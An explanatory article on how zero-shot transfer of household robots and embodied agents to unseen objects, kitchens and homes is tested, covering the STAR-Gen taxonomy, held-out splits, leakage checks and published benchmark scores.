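# Household robots and agents on unseen objects and in unknown homes: how zero-shot transfer is tested and what it shows

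## Household agents and the meaning of "unseen"

A household robot does chores such as clearing a table, making a bed or picking clothes off the floor. Research groups train its control software on a limited set of objects and rooms, and want to know how well it will work in homes that supplied none of the training data. Homes differ a great deal, in ways that affect even small movements. The announcement of Physical Intelligence's recent system *π0.5* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even if it has never seen that spoon or plate before. It must also work out where shoes belong and what is suitable for wiping up a spill. Robots in factories and warehouses avoid most of this variation because the operator decides in advance which objects will be there and where.

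For a long time, researchers rarely tested agents in new environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that much of the work on agents that learn by trial and reward tested them in the same environment they had trained in. Such agents often did badly when that environment changed slightly. The usual remedy is to keep some objects, rooms or tasks out of training and use them only for testing. What a good score on this held-out split means depends on what was new in it, and published work uses "unseen" and "zero-shot" for quite different things.

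### Planners and motor policies

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. There are two main kinds of household agent: those that output low-level actions and those that output high-level actions. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tests, defines a low-level action as a command that a robot can execute directly. For a robot arm, this is typically seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it rotates, and one for whether it is open or closed. A high-level action, such as "find a hand towel", stands for a sequence of low-level actions.

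A planner outputs high-level actions. It is usually an off-the-shelf model trained on text and images, with no robot training. The tester writes a prompt containing the instruction, the current camera image, the available skills and the history so far, often with a few worked examples. One household environment that Yang and colleagues built has eight types of skill, including "pick up", "open" and "slice", which combine with the objects in the scene to give 171 to 298 possible actions. *JustRUA* (2026) describes named skills like these as a common way to connect language models to robots. The simulator carries out the chosen actions, so correctly choosing "open the fridge" is not evidence that a real gripper could open the door.

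A policy is the learned rule that turns observations and an instruction into actions. In household robotics the word usually refers to a rule whose actions are motor commands. The dominant type is now the vision-language-action model (VLA), which starts as a pretrained vision and language model and then learns to output robot movements. Most of that learning is imitation. People operate robots remotely to produce demonstrations, and engineers adjust the model so that the demonstrated movements become more probable. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

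maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the demonstrations

Here o is what the robot observes (camera images and the positions of its joints), ℓ is the instruction in ordinary language, and a is a short sequence of movements. The model, π0.5, was trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from elsewhere, including other robots and captioned images from the web. Whether an object was "unseen" depends on all of that material, not only the 400 hours.

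Planners and motor policies are becoming harder to tell apart. The motor policy π0.5 first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces one second of motor commands to carry it out. Meanwhile, general-purpose models have started to output motor commands as text, which *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) calls "direct robot control". Progress has been fast. In early 2025, the best model that Yang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, averaged 28.9% on low-level manipulation. In *VIA* (2026), a coding agent with a visual interface to a robot reached success rates of 38%, 73% and 100% with three successively stronger OpenAI models.

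Broader tests give lower figures, and models still plan better than they manipulate objects. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks. The best planner completed 80.3% of the planning tasks. The best model at manipulation completed 47.8% of the manipulation tasks and ranked only around the middle in planning. Results for planning agents are therefore weak evidence about manipulation agents, and vice versa.

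### A trial, and a kitchen the robot has never entered

A trial is one attempt at a task from one starting state. In *EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which tests planners in simulation, the simulator begins each trial by resetting the scene, placing the agent at its starting point and giving it the task and a first-person image. The agent then repeatedly picks an action from a list, and the simulator executes it and returns a new image. The trial ends when the scene meets every success condition, when the agent gives a wrong answer to a question, or after 24 steps. An agent should not be able to pass by declaring the job done, and Huang and colleagues prevent this by independently checking the final state of the environment.

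Tests on a real robot need people to reset the scene. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in kitchens absent from its training data, and one of the chores was "dishes in sink". Someone sets out four items near the sink, such as plates, bowls, cutting boards or utensils, and gives the robot a short instruction like "place the dishes in the sink". The robot earns one point for each item it picks up and another for each item it gets into the sink, up to eight. Multi-stage trials like this take roughly two to five minutes, and the standard protocol was ten trials per task for each policy.

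A robot sent into such a kitchen for the first time could meet something new in any of these respects:

- **Layout:** where the sink is in relation to the dishes, and how much floor the robot has to turn on.
- **Furniture:** the height of the counter, the depth of the basin, a tap that gets in the way.
- **Dishes:** a bowl of an unfamiliar shape, or a kind of utensil that appears nowhere in the training data.
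- **Lighting:** glare on a steel sink, or a dim room in the evening.
- **Wording:** "clear up after lunch" in place of "put the dishes in the sink".
- **Starting positions:** of the robot and of the dishes, which may be spread out or stacked.

These six respects can vary separately. A "new kitchen" might be new in all six, or it might be the same model of fitted kitchen, with the same brand of plates, as one the agent has seen before.

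### Success over a range of conditions

A little notation helps in stating what a test measures. Write a test condition as

c = (home, objects, instruction, starting state)

and let s(c) be the probability that the policy completes the task in that condition. It is a probability because repeated attempts from the same starting state can end differently. Let D be a distribution over conditions, meaning a specification of how often each one comes up. Average success over D is then

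J(D) = the sum over all c of p(c) × s(c)

where p(c) is the probability of condition c under D. This is a simplified version of the expected return that Kirk and colleagues define, with plain success in place of a general reward. Nobody can compute J(D) exactly for real kitchens. A tester samples some conditions, runs trials and reports the fraction that succeed.

The generalisation gap compares two such averages:

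gap = J(training-like conditions) − J(held-out conditions)

A policy that succeeds in 90% of trials in kitchens like its training kitchens and 70% in held-out ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues point out that a small gap can mislead in two ways. A policy that acts at random fails everywhere, so its gap is about zero. The held-out conditions may also be easier than the training-like ones, which shrinks the gap or even makes it negative.

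In tests where π0.5 had to move an object named in the instruction, Physical Intelligence reported 83% success for kinds of object in the training data and 94% for kinds that were not, a gap of minus 11 points. The two averages cover different tasks, because the familiar objects went into either a drawer or a sink and the unfamiliar ones went only into a drawer. The gap is therefore not good evidence that unfamiliar objects are easier to handle. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside held-out performance, never in place of it, which seems right.

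There is a deeper limit on what a held-out score can establish. Suppose a tester samples kitchens from modern flats in one city and measures J(D) = 0.9. A buyer elsewhere has a different mix of kitchens, D′. Say that 70% of the buyer's conditions follow the tester's distribution and 30% are of a kind that never came up in the test, such as old farmhouse kitchens with deep stone sinks. Call that second group E. Then

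J(D′) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × J(E)

The test does not measure J(E), which could be anything from 0 to 1, so J(D′) could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93. If all of the buyer's conditions were of the untested kind, the score of 0.9 would not constrain J(D′) at all. Running more trials in the city flats does not narrow this range, because it only measures J(D) more precisely.

Drawing a broader conclusion requires an assumption linking the two sets of conditions, for example that a grasp that works on a hundred shapes of bowl will also work on the next. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees about performance in new conditions without such an assumption, because one can always construct cases where training does not help. These assumptions are often reasonable, but the held-out score does not provide the evidence for them.

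Held-out test conditions can also all fall within the range of the training data. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such a test measures interpolation, even though none of its conditions appeared in training. A robot trained at counters 85 and 95 centimetres high and tested at 90 has faced a new counter, but the result gives little indication of how it would cope with one at 110.

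*HEIR* (2026) compared several robot models, including π0.5, on its own everyday household scenarios. It found that existing openly released models generalised so poorly to these scenarios, often with severe execution failures, that testing them directly was uninformative, so it reported results after fine-tuning instead. Differences in the robot or the cameras may explain part of the problem, so this does not contradict the earlier successes in new homes. It does illustrate that a good score in one team's held-out kitchens guarantees little about performance in another team's.

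### What "zero-shot" leaves open

Zero-shot transfer is performance in a held-out condition with no data collection, tuning or practice there. Kirk and colleagues use a similarly strict definition, under which the policy may not train in the test environments or use any data from them. Neither definition requires everything about the condition to be new, and in practice most of it is familiar.

The dishes example tested a familiar chore in a new home. Black and colleagues state that all four tasks they scored this way were in the training data. The robots were of the same types that had gathered the household data, and plates and bowls are common objects. A robot that can do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes would be very useful, but the result supports a claim about new homes and gives no direct evidence about new chores.

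Other work uses "unseen" for a different kind of novelty. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to find and fetch objects by imitating a program that computes shortest paths. Training took place entirely in simulation, in about 200,000 computer-generated houses. The agent averaged 49.9% success in unseen simulated houses. It achieved 56% on a real robot with no adaptation, a test in which the main novelty was the physical world.

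In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested a familiar chore on a different robot. Their model had learned to fold shirts from data collected mostly on small, light arms, and they ran it on a pair of much heavier industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten expert operators, who also knew the task only from other robots, managed 80.6% on their first attempts with the heavy arms.

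For general-purpose models, "zero-shot" often describes how the model was trained, not whether the test scene is new. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) uses the term for a model with no robot-action training. By that definition, a model could work zero-shot in the same laboratory where its developers spent months refining the prompt and the interface. The results can still be impressive. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent without robot-specific training reached 73.2% on short tasks, ahead of the specially trained policies in the comparison. But such results don't establish how well a robot would work in a householder's own home.

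New tasks are generally harder than new surroundings. *Zero-WAM* (2026) explains that a policy can reuse movements it has learned when only the scene or the look of an object changes, but for an unseen task it must infer from the instruction how the interaction should unfold.

Even then it can be hard to establish that a task is unseen. Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot got partway after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then looked for where the model could have learned about air fryers. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that "a lot of searching" turned up two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related data from a public collection. The appliance was therefore not entirely new, though the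 full task apparently was. Ai and colleagues concede more generally that the breadth of their training data makes it difficult to quantify how novel their test instructions are. Outsiders will find this even harder because they don't hold the data.

### Average success and robustness

J(D) is an average, so it can be high even if the robot never works in some homes. Robustness means performance that holds across the whole stated range of conditions, including the bad ones. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of trials in each of ten kitchens, while another succeeds in 100% of trials in eight kitchens and 0% in the other two. Both have a J of 80%, but the second policy is useless to two of the households.

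The second pattern is quite plausible for real robots. Black and colleagues report that some homes posed persistent problems for π0.5, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. A robot that can't open a particular drawer today will probably fail on it again tomorrow, even if it does well in other homes.

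## Stating what is new and what stays the same

The first step in designing a test, or judging a published one, is to write down what is new and what stays the same. Without this, the claim that a robot "works in new homes" can't be checked, because a home may be new in only one or two respects and the claim doesn't specify which. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) call the evaluation of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each group picks its own kinds of novelty and rarely explains the choice. They propose a classification called STAR-Gen as a remedy.

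### A base task and one change to it

STAR-Gen starts from a base task, meaning a job that someone wants the robot to do, along with variations on it. The running example is "put carrot on plate". Formally, a task consists of a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A perturbation turns the base task into a slightly different task. Gao and colleagues classify perturbations by their effect on what the policy receives (camera images and an instruction) and what it has to produce (movements):

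- A perturbation is visual if it changes the distribution of the first camera images.
- It is semantic if it changes the instruction.
- It is behavioural if it changes the movements an expert would make, where an expert is a policy that succeeds at the task.

One change can meet several of these conditions, so there are seven possible categories.

| Category | Example, starting from "put carrot on plate" |
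|---|---|
| Visual | The plate is orange |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | The carrot looks the same but is heavier |
| Visual and behavioural | The counter is lower, or the carrot is a baby carrot |
| Semantic and behavioural | "Put carrot in sink", with the same scene |
| Visual and semantic | The instruction names the plate's colour, and both the plate and the wording change |
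| All three | A ball replaces the carrot, and the instruction becomes "put ball on plate" |

Purely behavioural changes are always ones the camera cannot see, such as changes in weight or friction, because a visible change would also count as visual. STAR-Gen divides the seven categories into 22 narrower "axes", such as camera viewpoint or the position of objects.

To interpret the word "unseen", a reader needs to know whether the change is behavioural. If only the plate's colour is new, the robot can succeed by repeating a movement it has already learned, as long as the colour doesn't cause errors. If the plate has a higher rim or the counter is lower, the old movement may knock the plate over or release the carrot in mid-air, so the robot needs a different one. A developer can truthfully report success in either case as success with "unseen" plates or kitchens.

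### The Bridge V2 tests

Gao and colleagues tried out the taxonomy in two sets of real-robot tests. The first used Bridge V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations, and a rebuilt version of one of its sink scenes. The four base tasks were putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, turning a pot upright, and moving a plate into the sink. The researchers added 55 perturbations covering 13 of the 22 axes and tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a third-party version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They ran five trials per condition for each model, or 885 trials across the three models.

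Before testing, the researchers collected 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task in the test scene and trained the models further on them, so that the base tasks would be familiar. Without this training, the publicly released OpenVLA could not put the plate in the sink, so changing the plate's colour could not have shown whether colour affected its performance. The results therefore concern changes to a practised task and are not evidence about zero-shot transfer to a new kitchen.

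The carrot and knife tasks start from the same scene, as do the pot and plate tasks, so a policy has to use the instruction to determine which task to do. This is a sensible precaution, because a policy that can infer the task from other cues may pass a rewording test without understanding the new wording. In simulated tabletop tests, *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the words of the instructions with random ones. One model's success rate fell only from 82.7% to 56.7% on the easiest level, although its instructions still contained pictures of the relevant objects. *LangGap* (2026) goes further, with several different tasks for each scene.

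Adding up the published trial counts for the three models gives these totals:

| Change | Category | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None (base tasks) | – | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Colour of the plate | Visual | 31 of 45 (69%) |
| Extra objects, or colour of the sink | Visual | 69 of 120 (58%) |
| Camera position | Visual | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Different verb, same meaning | Semantic | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Object named by its colour | Semantic | 14 of 60 (23%) |
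| Object named by its location | Semantic | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| General knowledge needed, or a typo | Semantic | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Lower counter | Visual and behavioural | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| Position of the object | Visual and behavioural | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| Size or shape of the object | Visual and behavioural | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| New destination | Semantic and behavioural | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| New action | Semantic and behavioural | 3 of 30 (10%) |
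| New kind of object | All three | 11 of 60 (18%) |

Overall, success fell from 85% on the base tasks to 38% on the perturbed ones. The models were weak on semantic changes, even though each contains a language model trained on a vast amount of text. They did much better with a new plate colour than with a new size or shape of object, as one would expect if they were mostly repeating known movements.

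However, the categories do not rank changes by difficulty. The models succeeded with a lowered counter almost as often as with a new plate colour, even though lowering the counter changes the correct movement. Moving the camera was close to the hardest change, although it leaves the correct movement the same. Each condition had only five trials, and five of the eight successes with a moved camera came from π0 in a single condition.

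A new kind of object can differ from familiar ones in several ways at once, so a failure could have several causes. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which tested a Google policy inside a video-generating model, found that in many failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy didn't follow the instruction and reached for a more familiar object instead. A tester who recorded only "failed on new object" might wrongly conclude that the robot couldn't grasp the object.

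### The two-armed tests

The second set of tests used ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, and models trained on a private collection of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It had 17 base tasks and 68 perturbations, covering seven axes. The tasks, such as tightening a bottle cap or folding a dress, were longer and needed more dexterity. Gao and colleagues reclassified the conditions from an earlier Google report, *Gemini Robotics* (Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, 2025). That report counts typos, a translation into Spanish and a blue-white cloth over the table as novelty. It also counts a medium or extra-small dress, because the training data contained only small ones.

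Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device consistently outperformed the other two models, a version of π0 and a smaller policy. The gap was widest with Spanish instructions, which it could sometimes follow and the others almost never could. The results come from 390 trials spread over 85 conditions and three models, or about one and a half trials per model per condition. They are therefore useful for comparing models across broad types of change, but are weak evidence about any one condition.

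### Weak links between kinds of novelty

If coping with novelty were a single general ability, a model that did well on one axis would tend to do well on the others. Gao and colleagues checked this with the Bridge V2 results. For each pair of axes they calculated the correlation between the models' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall in step, 0 if they show no linear relationship, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. They then averaged these figures:

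| Pairs of axes | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both visual | 0.84 |
| Both semantic | −0.07 |
| Both visual and behavioural | 0.36 |
| Both semantic and behavioural | 0.87 |
| From different categories | 0.02 |

The semantic figure is surprising because all of those axes involve understanding a changed instruction. But OpenVLA was the best model when the instruction named an object by its colour (8 successes in 20, against 3 for each of the others) and the worst when the instruction used a different verb (6 in 20, against 11).

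These correlations are fragile. The published trial counts for the three main models alone reproduce all four within-category averages, so each correlation rests on three data points. The figure of 0.87 comes from a single pair of axes, and it would have been 1.00 if MiniVLA had had one fewer success at new actions, or 0.50 with two fewer. The cross-category figure of 0.02 doesn't rule out a real relationship.

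The scores of individual models are better evidence, because a buyer with one robot cares about how well it handles each change. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, found that one model succeeded in 88.8% of simulated trials under severe lighting changes but 3.8% with a severely altered camera view, though both changes are visual. The benefits of extra training can be just as uneven. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that training for robustness carried over to new tasks well for changes in the robot's state (91.7%) but poorly for changes in camera calibration (20.8%). In the Bridge V2 tests, a version of OpenVLA trained on far more robot data averaged 48% on visual and behavioural axes, up from 22%, but did not improve significantly on camera position or on the size and shape of objects.

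Success with one kind of novelty is poor evidence of success with another, so a developer who has tested a robot on plates in new colours still has to test it on plates in new shapes.

### New relative to what?

The same change can be hard for one policy and easy for another, depending on what each has trained on. In *REALM* (2025), Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues tested three VLAs on ten simulated tasks, with about 4,000 attempts per model. They applied 14 of STAR-Gen's axes, plus a separate lighting change. An unseen object had the largest effect and a new object position the second largest, while lighting and blur had the least. That broadly fits the Bridge V2 results. But a new camera viewpoint ranked only eighth of 15 and sometimes improved performance. One likely reason is that these models had trained on DROID, a dataset with unusually varied viewpoints.

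In *RoboLab* (2026), another set of simulated tests, policies tolerated changes in the external camera's position but usually needed the camera on the robot's wrist to stay close to its normal position.

To state a claim properly, then, a tester has to compare the test with the training data. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, propose a way to do this automatically. Their tool, RADAR, retrieves the demonstrations most similar to a test task and asks a vision-language model to compare them. It then sorts the test into one of three groups:

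- **In-distribution:** at least one demonstration matches both the scene and the movement required.
- **Visual generalisation:** a demonstration has the right movement, but none with that movement also matches the scene.
- **Behavioural generalisation:** no demonstration has the right movement.

With the strongest model tested, RADAR classified 92.5% of simple pick-and-place tests correctly but only 55.2% of dress-folding tests, where the differences are harder to see. It can therefore help human labellers but not yet replace them.

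RADAR's results on the Bridge V2 tests show that the kind of generalisation a task tests depends on the training data it is compared with. None of the examples RADAR retrieved from the original Bridge V2 dataset contained the exact movement needed for any of the 35 test tasks. Compared with that dataset alone, even a new plate colour would count as behavioural generalisation. It counted as a purely visual change only because the researchers had added their own demonstrations of the base tasks. Anyone publishing a claim of generalisation should state which training data it is relative to, particularly if the developer fine-tuned the policy shortly before the test.

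### Rewriting a press claim

Suppose a press office described an experiment from the STAR-Gen study as "Our robot puts food away in a kitchen it has never seen, using objects it has never seen." In that experiment, Gao and colleagues ran the publicly released OpenVLA on "put carrot on plate" before any training in the test scene. The study's appendix has enough detail to fill in the following table.

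| Feature | In the test | Seen or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Putting a carrot on a plate | Seen |
| Object instance | A different carrot and a plate of a different colour, both similar in shape to the training ones | New |
| Object category | Carrot, plate | Seen |
| Layout | A rebuilt copy of a sink scene in the training data | Seen |
| Robot | The Bridge V2 platform | Seen |
| Camera | Roughly the original position, with small differences | Seen, approximately |
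| Instruction | "Put carrot on plate" | Seen |
| Starting state | Carrot and plate in positions unlike those in any demonstration, though other objects had been in similar ones | New |

The first half of the press claim does not survive. The sink may have stood in a different laboratory, but the researchers built it to match one in the training data. The second half is true only of the particular carrot and plate. An accurate version would be:

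*On the robot platform and in a copy of a sink scene from its training data, OpenVLA can follow the familiar instruction "put carrot on plate" when the carrot and plate are new examples in new positions. It did so in three of five trials.*

This is much less exciting, but another laboratory could test it. It would also need to give the rule for success, which is that the carrot must rest stably on the plate, out of the gripper, and the robot must not have knocked the plate over. It should also disclose that the researchers adjusted the scene until OpenVLA did reasonably well on this task, so three out of five makes the model look somewhat better than it is.

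For a claim about new homes, the entry in the layout row must be "new", and the other seven rows still need entries. If the training data is too broad for the developer to be sure whether something is new, as with some of π0.7's test instructions, the right entry is "unknown".

### What the taxonomy leaves out

STAR-Gen deals with short tasks and has no category for changes that arise only in long ones, such as having to do the steps in a different order. Gao and colleagues applied it to longer tasks on the two-armed robot, but clearing up a whole kitchen involves many decisions about what to do next, and a new home could easily disrupt those.

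It also assumes one change at a time, but a new home changes the layout, objects, lighting and starting positions together. In a small test of paired changes by Gao and colleagues, the three main models succeeded in 20 of 30 trials with extra objects and a new plate colour, and in 16 of 30 with a new object position and a lower counter. Those results are encouraging, but separate tests don't reliably predict combined ones. When Sawada and Kasahara applied six changes at once, the outcome differed from what the separate tests implied for up to 34.5% of starting states. Some of these states failed the combined test after passing every separate one, and others passed it after failing at least one.

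The seven categories cover every possible combination for a policy that uses images and language, though a policy that also uses touch would need more. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, chose the 22 axes from problems that earlier research had reported. They accept that the grouping is subjective and that others may find axes they missed.

The taxonomy does not measure how large a change is. A counter two centimetres lower and one twenty centimetres lower get the same label, although the second is probably much harder for the robot. Papers that use the labels should also report the size of each change.

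## Making a held-out split and checking it for leaks

After writing down what is supposed to be new, a tester has to keep it away from the policy until the test by dividing the available objects, rooms or tasks into training and test sets and checking the split for leaks. A leak is any route by which held-out material influenced the training, tuning or selection of the policy. Most leaks are accidental, and they usually raise the score.

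### Choosing what to hold out

The tester first chooses the unit that must stay entirely on one side of the split. This choice limits what a good score can show.

| Unit held out | Example of a test | What the agent may already know |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | A training mug in a new place in a training kitchen | The mug, the kitchen and the chore |
| Object instance | A new mug in a training kitchen | Similar mugs, and the kitchen |
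| Object category | The agent's first whisk, in a training kitchen | Similar shapes such as spoons, and the kitchen |
| Room | A new kitchen | The same models of mug and microwave |
| Whole home | A new home | Mass-produced furniture and appliances |

Holding out trials alone is the weakest option. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a set of simulated chores built from 2,685 combinations of task, object, destination and room. A planning program produced three demonstrations of each combination, with the agent and objects starting in different places, and at least three people described each demonstration in words. A random split of the resulting 25,743 descriptions would put descriptions of the same demonstration on both sides. Splitting by demonstration would fix that, but unless the tester holds out the whole kitchen, the agent could still train on putting a hot potato on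 the counter and then be tested on the same chore in the same kitchen, with only the starting positions changed.

Near-duplicate objects cause similar trouble. For *HomeRobot*, Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,535 virtual household objects from four collections and randomly assigned them to training or testing, so two almost identical mugs could end up on opposite sides. Grouping items before splitting them keeps near-duplicates together, such as the same product in two colours or two scans of the same flat. A tester can then find the most similar training item for each test item and inspect the closest pairs by eye.

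Developers also use scores to make many choices once training has started, such as when to stop, which version to keep and how to word the prompt. If those scores come from the test set, the test set becomes part of development. Developers therefore usually make these choices with a separate validation set and leave the test set untouched until the end. ALFRED has 108 rooms for training, 4 unseen rooms for validation and 8 other unseen rooms for the final test.

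The validation set should contain the same kind of novelty as the test set. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) paired ALFRED's simulated rooms with text games and compared ways of training an agent. Training in the simulated rooms gave 33.6% success in familiar rooms and 23.1% in unseen ones, while training in the text games gave 27.1% and 34.3%. A team that chose by performance in familiar rooms would have picked training in the simulated rooms, which did worse in unseen ones.

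### What four benchmarks held out

*Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a fourth benchmark, Language Rearrangement, which holds out instructions as well as houses. The scores below come from each team's main results at publication and are now out of date. ALFRED's two scores come from different versions of its agent.

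| Benchmark | Held out for testing | Shared with training | Familiar conditions | Held-out conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED (2019) | 8 of 120 rooms | Types of task and most kinds of object | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| ALFWorld (2020), text games | 134 games in unseen rooms | Six types of task, some pairings of object and furniture | 40% | 35% |
| ALFWorld (2020), simulated rooms | The same | The same | 19% | 10% |
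| HomeRobot (2023) | 10 of 60 homes, with 1,172 objects kept out of training | All 21 categories of furniture | – | 0.6%, or 14.8% with perfect object recognition |
| Language Rearrangement (2023) | 1,000 tasks, all in unseen houses | The robot's 70 skills | Nearly 100% | 42% |

People completed 91% of a sample of ALFRED's unseen test tasks, so the tasks were feasible. The learned agents did badly in new rooms, but not at everything. When Shridhar and colleagues scored single steps, with a penalty for long routes, the agents' score for walking to the right place fell from 51% in familiar rooms to 22% in unseen ones, while their score for heating an object rose from 85% to 89%. Shridhar and colleagues explain that microwaves look much the same from one kitchen to the next. A new room therefore tests navigation but hardly tests the use of new appliances.

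ALFWorld also tests transfer from text to simulated rooms. The agent learns in a text game, where it reads sentences such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1" and types commands such as "heat". In the simulated room, an image detector produces the same kind of sentence from the camera picture, and a controller turns each command into movements. Shridhar and colleagues also ran a version with perfect object detection and instant travel between places. In unseen rooms, the success rate was 35% in text and 26% in the idealised version. With the real detector and controller it was 10%, and it fell to 3% when people had written the goals in their own words.

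The agent received a map showing where the furniture was, even in unseen rooms, but a robot in an unfamiliar home would have to make its own map.

ALFWorld's seen and unseen sets differ in more than the rooms. The 140 seen games repeat combinations of task, object, furniture and room from training, with the objects moved or changed in number and appearance. The 134 unseen games all take place in new rooms, but probably only a few. Shridhar and colleagues describe both sets as validation sets, and ALFRED's unseen validation set contains only four rooms. If the unseen games come from those four, they are good evidence of how an agent performs there but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in other new rooms.

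HomeRobot separates new instances from new categories more carefully. Training used 1,363 objects. Another 748 were new examples of familiar categories, and 424 belonged to categories absent from training. The main results pool these two groups, so they don't show which was harder. Yenamandra and colleagues also describe one pool of unseen objects for both validation and testing, so the two sets may share objects even though they use different homes. In a real three-room apartment, with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar categories, the better of two systems succeeded in 4 of 20 trials.

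The Language Rearrangement results depend heavily on what is held out. Most of the trained agents succeeded nearly every time in new houses when the instructions came from training. When the instructions were new too, the best agent succeeded on 38% of those that reworded a familiar request and 45% of those that required new behaviour. Szot and colleagues could therefore have truthfully reported zero-shot success in unseen houses as nearly 100% with training instructions or 42% with new ones. They also define "novel objects" narrowly, as new pairings of an object with an instruction.

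### Scores in 2026

ALFRED scores rose a great deal by 2022, when *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reported that the best agent scored 40% in seen rooms and 36% in unseen ones. Scores from 2026 on the official unseen test are hard to find. *AgentSpec* (2026), for example, uses seven hand-picked ALFRED tasks and gives the agent a list of the objects visible nearby. This is a reasonable way to compare agent designs, but the results can't be compared with official scores.

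ALFWorld's text games are still popular, and the top scores are now very high. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1% for a fairly small language model trained on the games with reinforcement learning. In *ACCORD* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.7% of 109 tasks from the unseen split with a standard prompt, and 88.1% with a helper that tracks the state of the room.

Scores vary widely with the set-up. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma-4-26B solved 20.1% of games with a standard prompt and 65.7% with the paper's method. With the standard prompt, it completed 95.8% of simple pick-and-place games but none that involved cleaning, heating or cooling. These failures seem to come more from trouble with particular commands than from unfamiliar rooms.

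A reader has to check which games a score comes from. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) names only the 140 games in familiar rooms for evaluation, so its results on them are not evidence about new rooms. The split can sometimes be worked out from the score. Gemma's 95.8% is 23 successes out of 24, the number of pick-and-place games in the unseen set. It can't be a score on the 35 pick-and-place games in the seen set, because no whole number of successes out of 35 gives 95.8%.

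An episode count can also overstate how many distinct games were tested. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two trained agents over 128 episodes in unseen rooms, but these cover only 74 distinct games. One agent's success barely changed in the new rooms and the other's fell, leaving a gap of about 12 points. Because some games repeat, this is weaker evidence than 128 separate games would provide. *EVOKE* (2026) handles repeats better by grouping results from the same game when it calculates uncertainty.

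A score of 90% or more on ALFWorld's unseen games is weak evidence that an agent can adapt to an unusual home. ALFWorld comes with a hand-written program that searches for each object in the places where such objects are usually found. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that this program solves 122 of the 134 unseen games (91%) and 116 of the 140 seen ones (83%) within 60 steps. The program learns nothing from the training rooms, so the unseen games are not harder for it. An agent that knows the rules of the game and where household objects are usually kept can apparently do very well on the unseen games.

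### Finding leaks

An object can be absent from the robot data but present in the pretraining data, the images or text that trained an underlying model. HomeRobot's real-world test included lemons as an unseen category, but its object detector had learned from a very large collection of images that probably included lemons, so the category was probably new only to the robot's movement skills. A tester can search every dataset behind the system for the test objects, using synonyms and image similarity as well as exact labels. The robot maker Figure has checked its test objects against its task data, but that check doesn't cover pretraining data. When the developer of an underlying model keeps its data secret, the tester can only report the result as unknown.

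A language model may have been trained on material about ALFWorld, since the benchmark, its rules and its hand-written solver have been public since 2020. That material could include discussions, code or even transcripts of solved games. An 80.7% score can't be used to tell whether this happened. The best check is to create new games after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new sets. This is practical because ALFWorld generates each text game automatically from a logical description of a room. The new games should be about as hard as the old ones, which a tester can confirm by running the hand-written solver on both sets. If the solver does equally well on both but the language model does worse on the new set, memory of the benchmark is a likely explanation.

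A team that runs the unseen test, changes the prompt and runs it again is tuning to the test, even if the model never trains on it. This is hard to avoid with ALFWorld because, besides its training games, it has only two evaluation sets, seen and unseen. "Unseen" means that the rooms are new to the agent, though the researchers may already have looked at them. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* used the unseen games to settle a rule for classifying the agent's steps, then tested the rule on the seen games. This procedure is sound because the seen games had not been used to settle the rule. To check for repeated tuning, a reader needs a log of every run on the test set and of what changed afterwards. Organisers can also keep the test private and limit the number of entries.

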